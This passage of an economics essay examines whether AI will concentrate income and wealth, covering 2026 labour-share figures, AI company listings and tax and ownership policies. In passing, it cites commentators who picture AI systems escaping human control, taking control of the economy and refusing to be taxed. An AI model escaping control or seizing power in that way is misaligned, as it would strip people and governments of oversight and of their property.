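Albrecht is less convincing on the other route to a zero labour share, in which machines and people are perfect substitutes and labour becomes worthless however much capital there is. In the standard formula, perfect substitution keeps the wage constant, and labour's share still shrinks only as capital grows.

His main objection is sound, but it does little to ease the worry about inequality. He himself describes a middle case in which capital's share settles at 50, 60 or 70 percent. At 70 percent, household 10 in the earlier example would receive 47 percent of all income, up from 33. So AI could raise income concentration a great deal without reaching the end point Trammell and Patel describe.

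### Will people still pay for people?

Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*, an essay by the technology analyst Ben Thompson, predicts lasting demand for human work. The share of Americans working in agriculture fell from 81 percent in 1810 to 1 percent two centuries later, but new and better-paid jobs replaced the old ones. Thompson expects people to keep preferring human company, art and conversation, which would give work value because a person did it. He also asks whether it would matter who owned the robots if they could meet everyone's material needs.

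Some experimental evidence supports the preference. In an interview with Patel in mid-2026, Alex Imas, an economist at Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago, described asking people to pay real money for an art print. They offered much more for a unique print by a person than for one by AI. When the print was one of 500 copies, offers for the human one fell sharply, while offers for the AI one did not change. Imas thinks buyers were paying for a connection with the artist. He also thinks such demand could preserve ordinary jobs, such as that of a doctor who delivers a diagnosis after machines have done everything else.

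The farm example is weaker evidence, because people who left the land found work that machines could not do. Trammell told Patel that in a sense nothing has been fully automated yet. Even in computers and electronics, about half of the value goes to labour once suppliers and machinery makers are included.

The preference for services performed by people would also have to be very strong. If machines made everything else, labour's share of income would equal the share of all spending, including investment, that went to those services. To keep labour's share near its present level, about half of all spending would have to go to them. Very rich people don't spend that way. As Patel noted, Mark Zuckerberg pays for instructors and dancers, but most of his wealth stays in Meta's stock.

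Trammell now calls the effect of full automation on capital's share of income ambiguous. If people tire quickly of machine-made goods, they will spend the rest of their money on other people's work, but if new products keep appearing, they won't. He imagines a Mongolian of the distant past who predicts that people will soon have enough horses, yurts and yogurt and will then spend everything on singers. Instead, people invented other things to buy, and singers still receive a negligible share of spending. Trammell thinks the same will probably happen again, though he says it could go either way. Imas thinks the data needed to settle the question do not exist.

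### Would property rights survive?

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, agrees that the conclusion follows from the premises but finds the premises implausible. Trammell and Patel implicitly assume that people remain the main owners of capital, understand their investments and can rely on courts to protect claims of any size. Mowshowitz argues that if the law let AI systems own property, the ones that invested best would soon own nearly everything. If people no longer mattered as workers or soldiers, those in power would have little reason to respect what people owned. Thompson has the same doubt about property law.

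American property rights have changed before, even without AI. Emancipation abolished one of the largest forms of wealth in the South within a few years. So the assumption that today's shareholdings will carry the same rights for centuries is weak.

But the objection concerns a world in which AI systems outdo people at everything. If those systems took control, the division of wealth among people would hardly matter. The objection applies much less to an economy where AI replaces much of human labour but legislatures and courts still work. Albrecht's middle case describes such an economy, and it is the case we can learn something about from American history.

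### Labour's share in 2026

By the government's measure for businesses, workers' share of income was 52.7 percent in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). A broader Commerce Department measure, which compares all pay and benefits with the income of the whole economy, fell to 49.6 percent in the same quarter. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) notes that 2026 may become the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half.

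It is too early to blame AI for the fall in labour's share of income. Krugman (2026) writes in *AI, Rising Inequality and Rising Oligarchy* that the share was already falling rapidly before the AI boom. Imas mentions research suggesting that changes in accounting explain the long decline. Income that doesn't go to labour includes monopoly profit, which can grow without machines replacing workers. It also includes the cost of replacing worn-out equipment, so an economy that buys many short-lived chips will have a lower labour share even if its owners have no more to spend.

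Employment figures show little sign that AI is replacing workers on a large scale. Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, found little evidence of job losses across the economy, but some evidence that AI has made it harder for young people to enter certain occupations (Barr 2026, *Will Artificial Intelligence Broadly Raise Living Standards*, July speech).

Krugman expects slower wage growth, and perhaps falling real wages, without mass unemployment. His explanation does not depend on AI replacing workers. Data centres use vast amounts of capital and employ very few people, and money spent on them is not spent on houses and factories, which need more workers. The effect on wages comes from the construction boom and should fade if the boom ends, whereas the effect Trammell and Patel describe would grow as AI improved.

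### High share prices and lasting income

The rise in wealth is easier to connect with AI because much of it has come through the stock market. Shares made up a record 33 percent of household wealth at the end of 2025, compared with about 27 percent at the peak of the internet boom in early 2000, according to Axios' *Stocks drive record share of American wealth*. The richest tenth of households owned about 87 percent of those shares.

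Stock market listings in 2026 turned private stakes into some of the largest fortunes on record. Elon Musk's holdings in SpaceX and Tesla made him the first trillionaire, worth about $1.1 trillion on the day SpaceX went public. *Here's who's getting the richest from Anthropic's $81 billion IPO* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that each of Anthropic's seven founders held about $20 billion of stock the day after its listing. They have pledged 80 percent of that stock to philanthropy, but the pledges are not binding. *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) put the employees' options and other stock at more than $270 billion at the first day's closing price.

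These figures depend on share prices, which can fall. *Fourteen to One* (Herbst, 2026) gives one estimate that Anthropic's founders and staff were worth $433 billion at that close, just above the $432 billion that the poorest third of American households owned together. By the following afternoon, the company's shares had dropped from about $97 to $85, lowering that total and costing each founder almost $3 billion on paper.

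Share prices depend on expected future profits. Investors who want 5 percent a year from a company worth $1.1 trillion need it to earn $55 billion a year eventually. SpaceX lost $8.7 billion between the start of 2025 and March 2026, and Morningstar analysts thought its shares "significantly overvalued", according to the Associated Press's *SpaceX stock soars in debut and makes Elon Musk the first trillionaire* (2026). If the profits don't arrive, much of this wealth will disappear, as stock market wealth did after 1929.

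But a stock market crash would not undo most of the rise in wealth concentration since 1990. Trammell and Patel report that the richest 1 percent own 54 percent of the stock that households hold. If stock is a third of all household wealth, it makes up about 18 points of the top 1 percent's 32.5 percent share of wealth. If stock prices halved and nothing else changed, that share would fall to about 28 percent, well above the 22.5 percent of 1990.

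### Compared with the Gilded Age

The largest fortunes are bigger now, relative to the economy. In *AI in an Age of Oligarchy*, Krugman (2026) thinks AI would have done much less harm had it arrived in the 1950s, when taxes were steeply progressive and regulation was strong. Below the very top, ownership is wider than it was. Amazon and Google, which millions of people own through funds and pensions, held stakes in Anthropic worth about $316 billion, more than twice the founders' combined stakes of $142 billion. But the rich still own most of the value, and 42 percent of Americans own no shares.

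Fewer people control AI companies than own them, as was true of Standard Oil when nine trustees ran it. Anthropic's founders own a minority of its shares but have 50.1 percent of the votes. Musk owns less than half of SpaceX, but a special class of shares gives him sweeping control.

The leading firms have grown faster this time. Anthropic reached a value of about $1 trillion five years after its founding, while Rockefeller, who already ran a monopoly in 1882, was worth about $900 million in 1913. But the evidence of gains across the whole economy is still clearer for the Gilded Age. Geloso estimates that the incomes of the bottom 90 percent more than doubled between 1870 and 1910, and no comparable gain from AI has yet appeared in ordinary incomes.

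Market power is harder to compare, because Standard Oil had a monopoly and the leading AI firms still compete. Barr describes forces that could leave only a few of them, since larger firms have more data and computing power and can use their own AI to build better AI. He also describes the opposite case, in which AI becomes a cheap commodity and the gains spread widely. The history of railways gives some support to this second case. Trammell and Patel note that most of the growth that railways made possible went to the people who shipped and bought goods, not to the railways' owners. Even so, railways produced some of the largest fortunes of the period.

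AI differs most from Gilded Age industry in its demand for labour. Railways, mines and mills needed enormous numbers of people, and real wages rose by about 40 percent between 1860 and 1890 even as millions of immigrants arrived. Workers who could stop production also had some hope of bargaining for more. AI may let owners expand without hiring.

AI could still make pay more equal among people who keep their jobs. Barr cites an experiment in which professionals using AI did writing tasks 40 percent faster and 18 percent better. Those who had done worst without it gained the most. That would resemble the Great Compression, which was a narrowing of wages rather than of company ownership.

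Workers who lose their jobs to automation may find new ones that pay less. Telephone companies automated their switchboards gradually between 1920 and 1940, and many of the operators found other work at lower pay. Imas fears a gradual decline like this more than a sudden rise in unemployment, because governments respond quickly to an emergency but might not respond to a gradual decline at all.

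## Which of the earlier policies could counter AI-driven concentration?

Some of the policies credited with the mid-century fall in wealth concentration depended on conditions that AI may change. Unions raised pay because employers needed workers, and cheap mortgages spread wealth because families had wages to repay them with. Taxes on profits and fortunes don't depend on either condition, and they would apply to more money if AI raised owners' income. How much each policy could do now depends largely on how many workers AI replaces.

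### Four scenarios

Nobody can forecast that with confidence, so *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) presents four scenarios for the next 30 years, without estimating how likely each one is. All four add to the forecasts of the Congressional Budget Office, which expects productivity to grow by 1.1 percent a year.

| Scenario | Extra productivity growth, points a year | Jobs lost, percent of labour force | Extra output after 30 years, percent | Who gets the extra income | Suitable responses |
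|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared growth | 0.5 | 0 | 16 | Everyone, in proportion | Let benefits and public spending grow with the economy |
| Unequal growth | 0.5 | 0 | 16 | Richest fifth | Also raise taxes at the top and widen benefits or free services |
| Job churn | 0.5 | 2 | 16 | Richest fifth | Also expand unemployment benefits, wage insurance and training |
| Capital wins | 1.0 | 6 | 35 | Capital owners in the richest fifth | Also consider public jobs, a basic income, higher taxes on capital and public ownership |

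Even shared growth would require some policy decisions. Under current law, Social Security payments to people who have already retired rise with prices but not with wages, so retirees would fall behind workers.

If AI shifts income from labor to capital, existing taxes would collect relatively little of the gain. The richest fifth of households pay 25.9 percent of their income in federal tax on average, but Dynan and colleagues estimate that these households' extra capital income would be taxed at only about 15 percent. They estimate a 10 percent rate on new investments that earn an ordinary return. The rate on older assets and exceptional profits is 28 percent, which combines the 21 percent corporate tax with an effective 9 percent tax on capital gains. The average of the two rates is 19 percent, which they lower to 15 to allow for evasion.

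The gap between 15 and 25.9 percent has a large effect on the federal debt. With the lower rate, the debt after 30 years is smaller than forecast by 49 percent of GDP. If the richest fifth received the same extra income partly as pay, the debt would be smaller than forecast by 94 percent of GDP.

### Taxing consumption and exceptional profits

Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, start from the same problem. Modern governments rely mainly on taxing wages, so if workers' share of national income fell, governments would run short of money just as more people needed help. A 30 percent tax on wages raises 18 percent of national income when workers receive 60 percent of that income, but 9 percent when they receive 30 percent.

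One proposal would replace much of the wage tax with a tax on consumption. Suppose a woman has $100,000 and every purchase carries a 25 percent tax. She can buy goods worth $80,000 today. If she invests the money until it doubles, she can buy goods worth $160,000. Either way, the tax cuts what she can buy by a fifth, so it gives her no reason to save less. It also reaches fortunes made before the tax began, since their owners must pay it when they spend.

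But very rich people spend only a small share of their wealth each year. A billionaire who spends 1 percent of his wealth each year, including the tax, pays 0.2 percent of his wealth in this tax. The tax reduces what his fortune can buy by a fifth, but he keeps the same shares and votes. A consumption tax could therefore pay for generous benefits without much changing who owns the country's companies.

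Korinek and Lockwood would also tax economic rent more heavily, because such a tax does not discourage investment. An investor who needs a 5 percent return and gets 25 would still have invested if the government had taken most of the difference. But rent is hard to distinguish from a reward for risk. Suppose ten investors each put $100 million into a different AI start-up. Nine lose everything and the tenth ends up with $1.5 billion, so together they have made $500 million. A 50 percent tax on the winner's gain takes $700 million and leaves the group with less than it put in. If the government also refunds half of every loss, it pays out $450 million and keeps $250 million, exactly half of the group's profit. With these refunds the tax would not discourage investment, but a legislature seems very unlikely to pay them to failed AI investors.

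Popular proposals to tax AI itself only partly fit this scheme. A tax on each use of a chatbot works like a sales tax if consumers pay it. If a hospital or factory pays it, or if the tax falls on computing equipment, it discourages investment that would have made everyone richer. Korinek and Lockwood would keep taxes on AI equipment for a much later stage, when AI systems use most of the economy's output for purposes other than human consumption.

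At that stage, they think, governments would have to decide how much AI capital to tax away and how much to leave to grow, as a forester decides how much timber to cut. In their simplest model, the best yearly tax on AI capital equals the rate at which people discount the future, usually about 4 percent. Suppose $100 of AI capital grows by 10 percent a year. A 10 percent tax would take all the growth and raise $10 every year. A 4 percent tax would raise only $4 at first, but the capital would keep growing by 6 percent a year, and after 16 years the tax would raise more each year than the 10 percent tax.

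In a published comment, *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, Weinzierl (2025) disputes how new these ideas are. Most rich countries already have a value-added tax, which is a tax on consumption. The United States doesn't, but it lets people deduct so much saving that its income tax resembles a consumption tax for most households. Governments everywhere also tax dividends, interest and profits, whatever the theory recommends, and Weinzierl thinks they do so partly to make the economic system seem legitimate. He is more worried about people who lose their careers. He also asks why AI systems that had escaped human control in the late stage would let anyone tax them.

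The American record supports him on capital. For most of the 1950s and 1960s, the federal government taxed company profits at about 50 percent, and average wealth still grew steadily. Heavier taxes on capital would be a return to earlier policy, though the economy then depended far more on workers.

### What billionaires pay now

Today's taxes fall lightly on the largest fortunes. Balkir, Saez and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Tax Do US Billionaires Pay?*, matched the Forbes list of the 400 richest Americans with tax returns. They measured all taxes against economic income, which counts business profits even when they don't appear on the owner's return. In 2018–20 the top 400 paid 24 percent, compared with 30 percent for the whole population and 45 percent for the people with the highest pay. The top 400 had paid 30 percent in 2010–17.

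The estate tax takes little of this group's wealth. When members died, it took 7 percent of their wealth if they were single and 0.8 percent if they were married, although the top rate is 40 percent. The deduction for surviving spouses explains much of the difference between single and married members.

Balkir and colleagues also found that the top 400 gave 0.6 percent of their wealth to charity each year, or 11 percent of their economic income. That implies an income of about 5.5 percent of wealth and taxes of about 1.3 percent.

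The Cato Institute calls such estimates flawed and says that corrected figures show a highly progressive system. As in the disagreement over top income shares, much depends on income that doesn't appear on tax returns. Equitable Growth notes that researchers also differ on which taxes to count, and that some leave out state and local ones. The finding on estates is harder to dispute because it doesn't require an estimate of income, though it relies on Forbes's guesses about what people owned.

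State income tax also collects little from the newest fortunes. Boll, Saez and Zucman (2026), in *California Billionaires*, estimate that the state's billionaires own more than $2 trillion, and that their wealth rose 144 percent between 2023 and 2025, fuelled by the AI boom. They pay about 0.2 percent of their wealth a year in state income tax. Most of the new wealth is unrealised gains, which the income tax doesn't touch.

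### A minimum tax on large fortunes

Zucman proposes that everyone with more than $100 million pay at least 2 percent of their wealth in tax each year. Someone with $1 billion who already paid $5 million in income tax would owe another $15 million.

The effect of such a tax depends on how fast fortunes grow. The table compares an untaxed fortune with one taxed at exactly 2 percent of its value. As in the earlier mid-century example, the owner spends 1 percent of the fortune each year and national wealth grows by 3 percent.

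| Yearly return, percent | Share of the return the tax takes, percent | Relative size after 30 years, untaxed | Relative size after 30 years, taxed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 40 | 1.34 | 0.75 |
| 7 | 29 | 2.37 | 1.34 |
| 10 | 20 | 5.47 | 3.14 |

The tax would shrink a fortune relative to the country's wealth if the fortune earned an ordinary return, but it would only slow the growth of one that earned 10 percent. Zucman's own figures suggest that the largest fortunes are closer to the second kind. Between 1987 and 2026, the wealth of the world's richest 3,000 or so households grew by 7.5 percent a year after inflation, while average wealth per adult grew by 2.5 percent. Some of that growth came from new billionaires replacing old ones, so the average member did worse than the group. Still, subtracting two points from 7.5 leaves 5.5 percent, more than twice the growth rate of average wealth.

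A 2 percent wealth tax takes $20 million from a $1 billion fortune whether it earned 4 percent or 40 percent that year. An income tax that covered unrealised gains would take ten times as much from the owner who earned 40 percent as from the one who earned 4 percent. The income tax seems the better design for AI fortunes, but the government would have to give something back when share prices fell, as Anthropic's did the day after its listing.

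Zucman's 2 percent wealth tax would raise a lot of money, but not enough to replace wages. The richest 0.1 percent of households own nearly $28 trillion, and 2 percent of that is $560 billion, or about $1,650 per American. The tax would raise less than that, because it would exempt households in that group with under $100 million and let the rest subtract taxes they had already paid. Dynan and colleagues estimate that a basic income of $15,000 a year for everyone would cost more than $5 trillion, which is nearly everything the federal government now spends apart from defence and interest.

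Valuation is a practical obstacle to any wealth tax. Listed shares have a price every day, but a private AI company may go a year between sales of its stock, and its founder may not have the cash to pay the tax. Founders' special voting shares add another problem if the tax treats votes as ownership. Anthropic's founders own about 13 percent of the company but have half of the votes, so a 5 percent tax of this kind would cost them about 19 percent of their shares. The Tax Foundation warned that California's proposal might affect some founders this way, as InvestmentNews' *California's billionaire tax would cost more than 5%, warns think tank* (2026) reported.

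Owners can also avoid a tax by moving. Trammell and Patel conclude that after full automation only a steeply progressive tax on capital, applied worldwide, could prevent extreme inequality. The case for a worldwide tax gets stronger as labour matters less, because a company run by machines could move more easily than a factory with thousands of workers, and could settle wherever power is cheap and taxes are low. No group of governments has come close to the agreement such a tax would need. A federal tax would be harder to escape by emigrating, because the United States taxes its citizens wherever they live, but it isn't clear that the Constitution allows a federal tax on wealth.

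Dynan and colleagues quote the law professor Zachary Liscow, who thinks all this is unnecessary. He calculates that about 60 percent of the economic income of the top 0.1 percent is already subject to tax. He would raise the existing rates on high incomes and company profits, and end the rule that cancels income tax on gains when the owner dies. But his figure covers about 137,000 households, and far more of the gains of the top 400 go untaxed. Ending the rule on inherited gains would tax even those households, but only when the owner dies.

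### The California vote

The first real test of such a tax came in November 2026, when California voted on Proposition 40. The measure would have imposed a one-time tax of 5 percent on the net worth of every billionaire who lived in the state on 1 January 2026. Real estate and pensions were generally exempt, according to the Legislative Analyst's Office's *Proposition 40* (2026), the official analysis for voters, and nine tenths of the money would have gone to health care.

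The fixed date meant that nobody could escape the tax by moving later, as Roosevelt Forward's *California is putting billionaires on defense (with Emmanuel Saez)* (2026) explained. But people could still leave before that date. *The Fiscal Losses from California's Billionaire Tax Act*, a critical blog post by libertylensecon, estimates that nearly 30 percent of the wealth in question had left with the few billionaires who announced a move, and that the tax would raise at most $67.5 billion. Boll and colleagues expected about $100 billion. They disclose that Saez gave the campaign unpaid advice on the design.

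Opponents said the state would lose income tax every year as billionaires left. *Wealth Tax Would Cost State More Than $3.5 Billion*, from CalTax, an association that campaigned against the measure, puts the yearly loss above the $3.2 billion that Boll and colleagues estimate all California billionaires pay in state income tax. The study behind CalTax's figure also counted some other taxes, but the figure still looks too high. The Legislative Analyst's Office expected a loss of less than $1 billion a year. Even if the critics were right on both counts, the state would take about 19 years to lose as much as it had collected from the tax.

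About 52 percent of voters rejected the tax. Wealthy opponents spent $378.4 million, which also paid for campaigns on two rival measures, while supporters raised $33.5 million, according to Hong (2026) in *Silicon Valley's richest outspent supporters more than 10 to one*. Google co-founder Sergey Brin gave about $102 million. The campaign was cheap for the billionaires as a group, at about 0.4 percent of what the tax might have taken from them.

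Voters also narrowly passed one of the rival measures, Proposition 42, which forbids new state taxes on owning financial assets or other personal property. Only another popular vote can undo it. But in the same election they made permanent a higher income tax on people who earn more than about $371,000, which raises an estimated $5 billion to $15 billion a year, according to the California Secretary of State's voter guide. Washington's voters kept a 9.9 percent tax on household income above $1 million, and Colorado's adopted higher rates for high earners, according to ABC News' *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback* (2026).

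So these voters supported taxing high incomes but narrowly rejected taxing large holdings. That distinction matters a great deal for AI, because an income tax applies to an engineer's salary and the shares she sells, but not to the larger fortune of a founder who sells none of his shares.

The result is weaker evidence about a national tax. Governor Gavin Newsom opposed Proposition 40 because he thought billionaires would leave the state, and he supports a national minimum tax on them. The outcome would have reversed if three voters in a hundred had switched sides, so the spending could have decided it. The governor's opposition could also have done so, as could doubts about a one-time tax whose date had already passed. The union behind the measure plans to try again in 2028.

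Scheve and Stasavage found that governments taxed the rich heavily when they had conscripted mass armies. Nothing about AI resembles conscription so far, though widespread job losses might create a similar sense that some people had sacrificed for other people's gains.

### Giving the public a share

A government could own part of companies instead of taxing their profits each year. Dynan and colleagues see three advantages. Selling off a public fund is politically harder than cutting a tax, which a narrow majority in Congress can do. People may regard a dividend as something they own, whereas they may see a benefit as charity. Companies also work hard to avoid taxes, largely so that they can pay more to shareholders, and the public would now be among those shareholders.

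If the government borrows $100 billion at 4 percent to buy shares that return 7 percent, it gains $3 billion a year, or about $9 per person, but it loses money if the market falls. Buying shares at the market price spreads future gains a little but doesn't reduce existing fortunes, because the sellers receive what their shares are worth.

Taking the shares as a tax would transfer wealth directly. The legal scholars Jeremy Bearer-Friend and Sarah Polcz have proposed that generative AI firms make a one-time tax payment in their own stock. This also solves the problem of valuation, because a company can hand over 5 percent of its stock without anyone knowing its price. Five percent of a company worth $1.1 trillion would be $55 billion, or about $160 per American. A large public stake would need a much larger levy on many companies. It would also be difficult to decide which companies count as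 AI firms, since a company like Amazon sells groceries, rents out computers and owns part of Anthropic.

When a fund invests also matters. A fund that bought only listed shares would have missed most of Anthropic's growth, as small savers did. To buy private shares, officials would have had to pick start-ups, and some of their picks would have been embarrassing failures. Korinek and Lockwood list a cheaper alternative, the windfall clause, in which a company promises in advance to share exceptional profits. These promises are voluntary, like the pledges by Anthropic's founders to give away most of their stock.

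The closest mid-century parallel to wide share ownership is home ownership, but families paid for their houses out of their wages. If AI cuts wages, people can't buy shares that way, so the government would have to give shares away. Giving them to everybody would at least avoid the worst feature of the housing programmes, in which lenders and officials decided who qualified and shut out most Black families.

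Dynan and colleagues describe two kinds of individual account. In one, each person receives a claim on a national fund at birth or on reaching adulthood, can't sell it, and draws an income from it in old age, much like Social Security. In the other, each young adult receives shares in an index fund and may sell them, perhaps with a penalty. That is closer to owning a house, but people who lost their jobs to AI would probably be the first to sell, and in a bad decade the shares would gradually return to the rich.

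Neither kind of account would give citizens much say over the companies. Anthropic's founders, with half of the votes, would keep control even if a public fund owned most of the stock. Trammell and Patel argue that political power follows economic power, and that "only redistributing capital itself" can keep both widely spread. If they are right, policymakers need to pay as much attention to voting rights as to dividends.

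### Unions and wage rules

A union can raise pay only up to the point where the employer would rather do without its members. Suppose an insurance clerk's work is worth $60 an hour to the company, and nonunion clerks earn $25. If only people can do the work, the union can bargain for up to $60, but if AI can do it for $40, the limit falls to $40. If AI can do it for $27, the union can win a raise of at most $2, or 8 percent, which is less than the 10 to 20 percent that union households have typically gained. Once AI costs less than $25, the company will replace the clerks whether they have a union or not.

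A law like the Wagner Act would help more clerks to organise, but it wouldn't raise that limit. In the 1940s, when unions did most to narrow pay gaps, the draft and war production had made workers scarce. AI would make workers less scarce in the jobs it can perform.

Unions have won protection from automation where a strike can still halt valuable work. Hollywood's writers struck for almost five months in 2023 and won a contract that limits how studios may use AI to write scripts. Dockworkers on the Atlantic and Gulf coasts ratified a six-year contract in 2025 that raises wages by 62 percent and keeps a ban on fully automated terminals. Such contracts delay the replacement of union members but don't give workers a share of the income from automation. Only one American employee in ten belongs to a union.

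Minimum wages also work less well where machines can replace workers. When an extension of the minimum wage took effect in 1967, employers had no machine that could replace a cook or a nursing aide, and most workers kept their jobs at higher pay. A high minimum is still likely to raise pay without many job losses in care and kitchens, but it would probably work less well in call centres, where AI can replace more workers.

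The government could instead make people cheaper to hire. Dynan and colleagues note that abolishing payroll taxes would cut the cost of employing someone by roughly 15 percent. For the insurance clerk, that would lower the price AI has to beat from $25 to about $21. But payroll taxes pay for Social Security and Medicare, and workers defend those programmes partly because they feel they have earned the benefits.

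For people who do lose their jobs, the best-tested idea is wage insurance. A federal programme for workers displaced by trade paid those aged 50 and over half the difference between their old and new wages for up to two years, capped at $10,000 in total. Studies found that it got people back to work sooner and didn't noticeably lower their long-run earnings. Congress let the programme lapse in 2022.

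If jobs disappeared for good, the government could hire people directly, as it did in the 1930s. The Works Progress Administration employed about 3 million people when the labour force was about 50 million. Modern construction needs skilled workers and heavy equipment, so Dynan and colleagues suggest public jobs caring for children and old people instead. In one American survey they cite, 39 percent preferred guaranteed public jobs in a world where robots did most work, and 31 percent preferred a monthly payment. All of these measures would support workers' incomes, which is the first need, but they would not change who owns companies.

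### Antitrust

Antitrust reduces fortunes only if it reduces profits, and the leading AI companies still compete with one another. Breaking one of them up today would remove little monopoly profit and would give its shareholders stock in the pieces, as the breakup of Standard Oil did.

Suits that stop a company from buying its rivals or tying up customers are more promising, because they act before a monopoly's owners have made their gains. The Justice Department sought something similar in its case against Google's search monopoly. It asked the court to make Google sell its stakes in AI companies, including Anthropic, but dropped the demand in March 2025, when Anthropic was worth about $60 billion. A forced sale would have moved a very large later gain from Google's shareholders to whoever bought the Anthropic stake. The buyers would probably have been large investment funds, so the effect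 on household wealth might have been small.

If a few companies came to dominate AI, Korinek and Lockwood's analysis supports a heavy tax on their exceptional profits, which would still leave their investment worthwhile. Regulators could also cap prices, as state commissions did for electricity. Either policy would share the gains more directly than breaking up the companies, though a price cap is hard to set for a product that changes every few months.

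### When to act

A government that waits can match its response to what AI has done, but it may wait too long. Dynan and colleagues point out that most of the debate about Chinese imports came after workers and towns had been badly hurt. In their capital-wins scenario, delay would also leave the owners who gain most better able to block a response. The campaign against Proposition 40 gives some idea of how they might do it.

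They suggest starting with a modest fund that buys shares and a revived programme for displaced workers, and expanding later if necessary. Congress could also write triggers into law, so that the fund would start buying shares when capital's part of national income passed a set level. The triggers would need careful drafting, because in the third quarter of 2026 one official measure put workers' share of income just above half and the other put it just below. A trigger set at half would have started purchases under only one of them.
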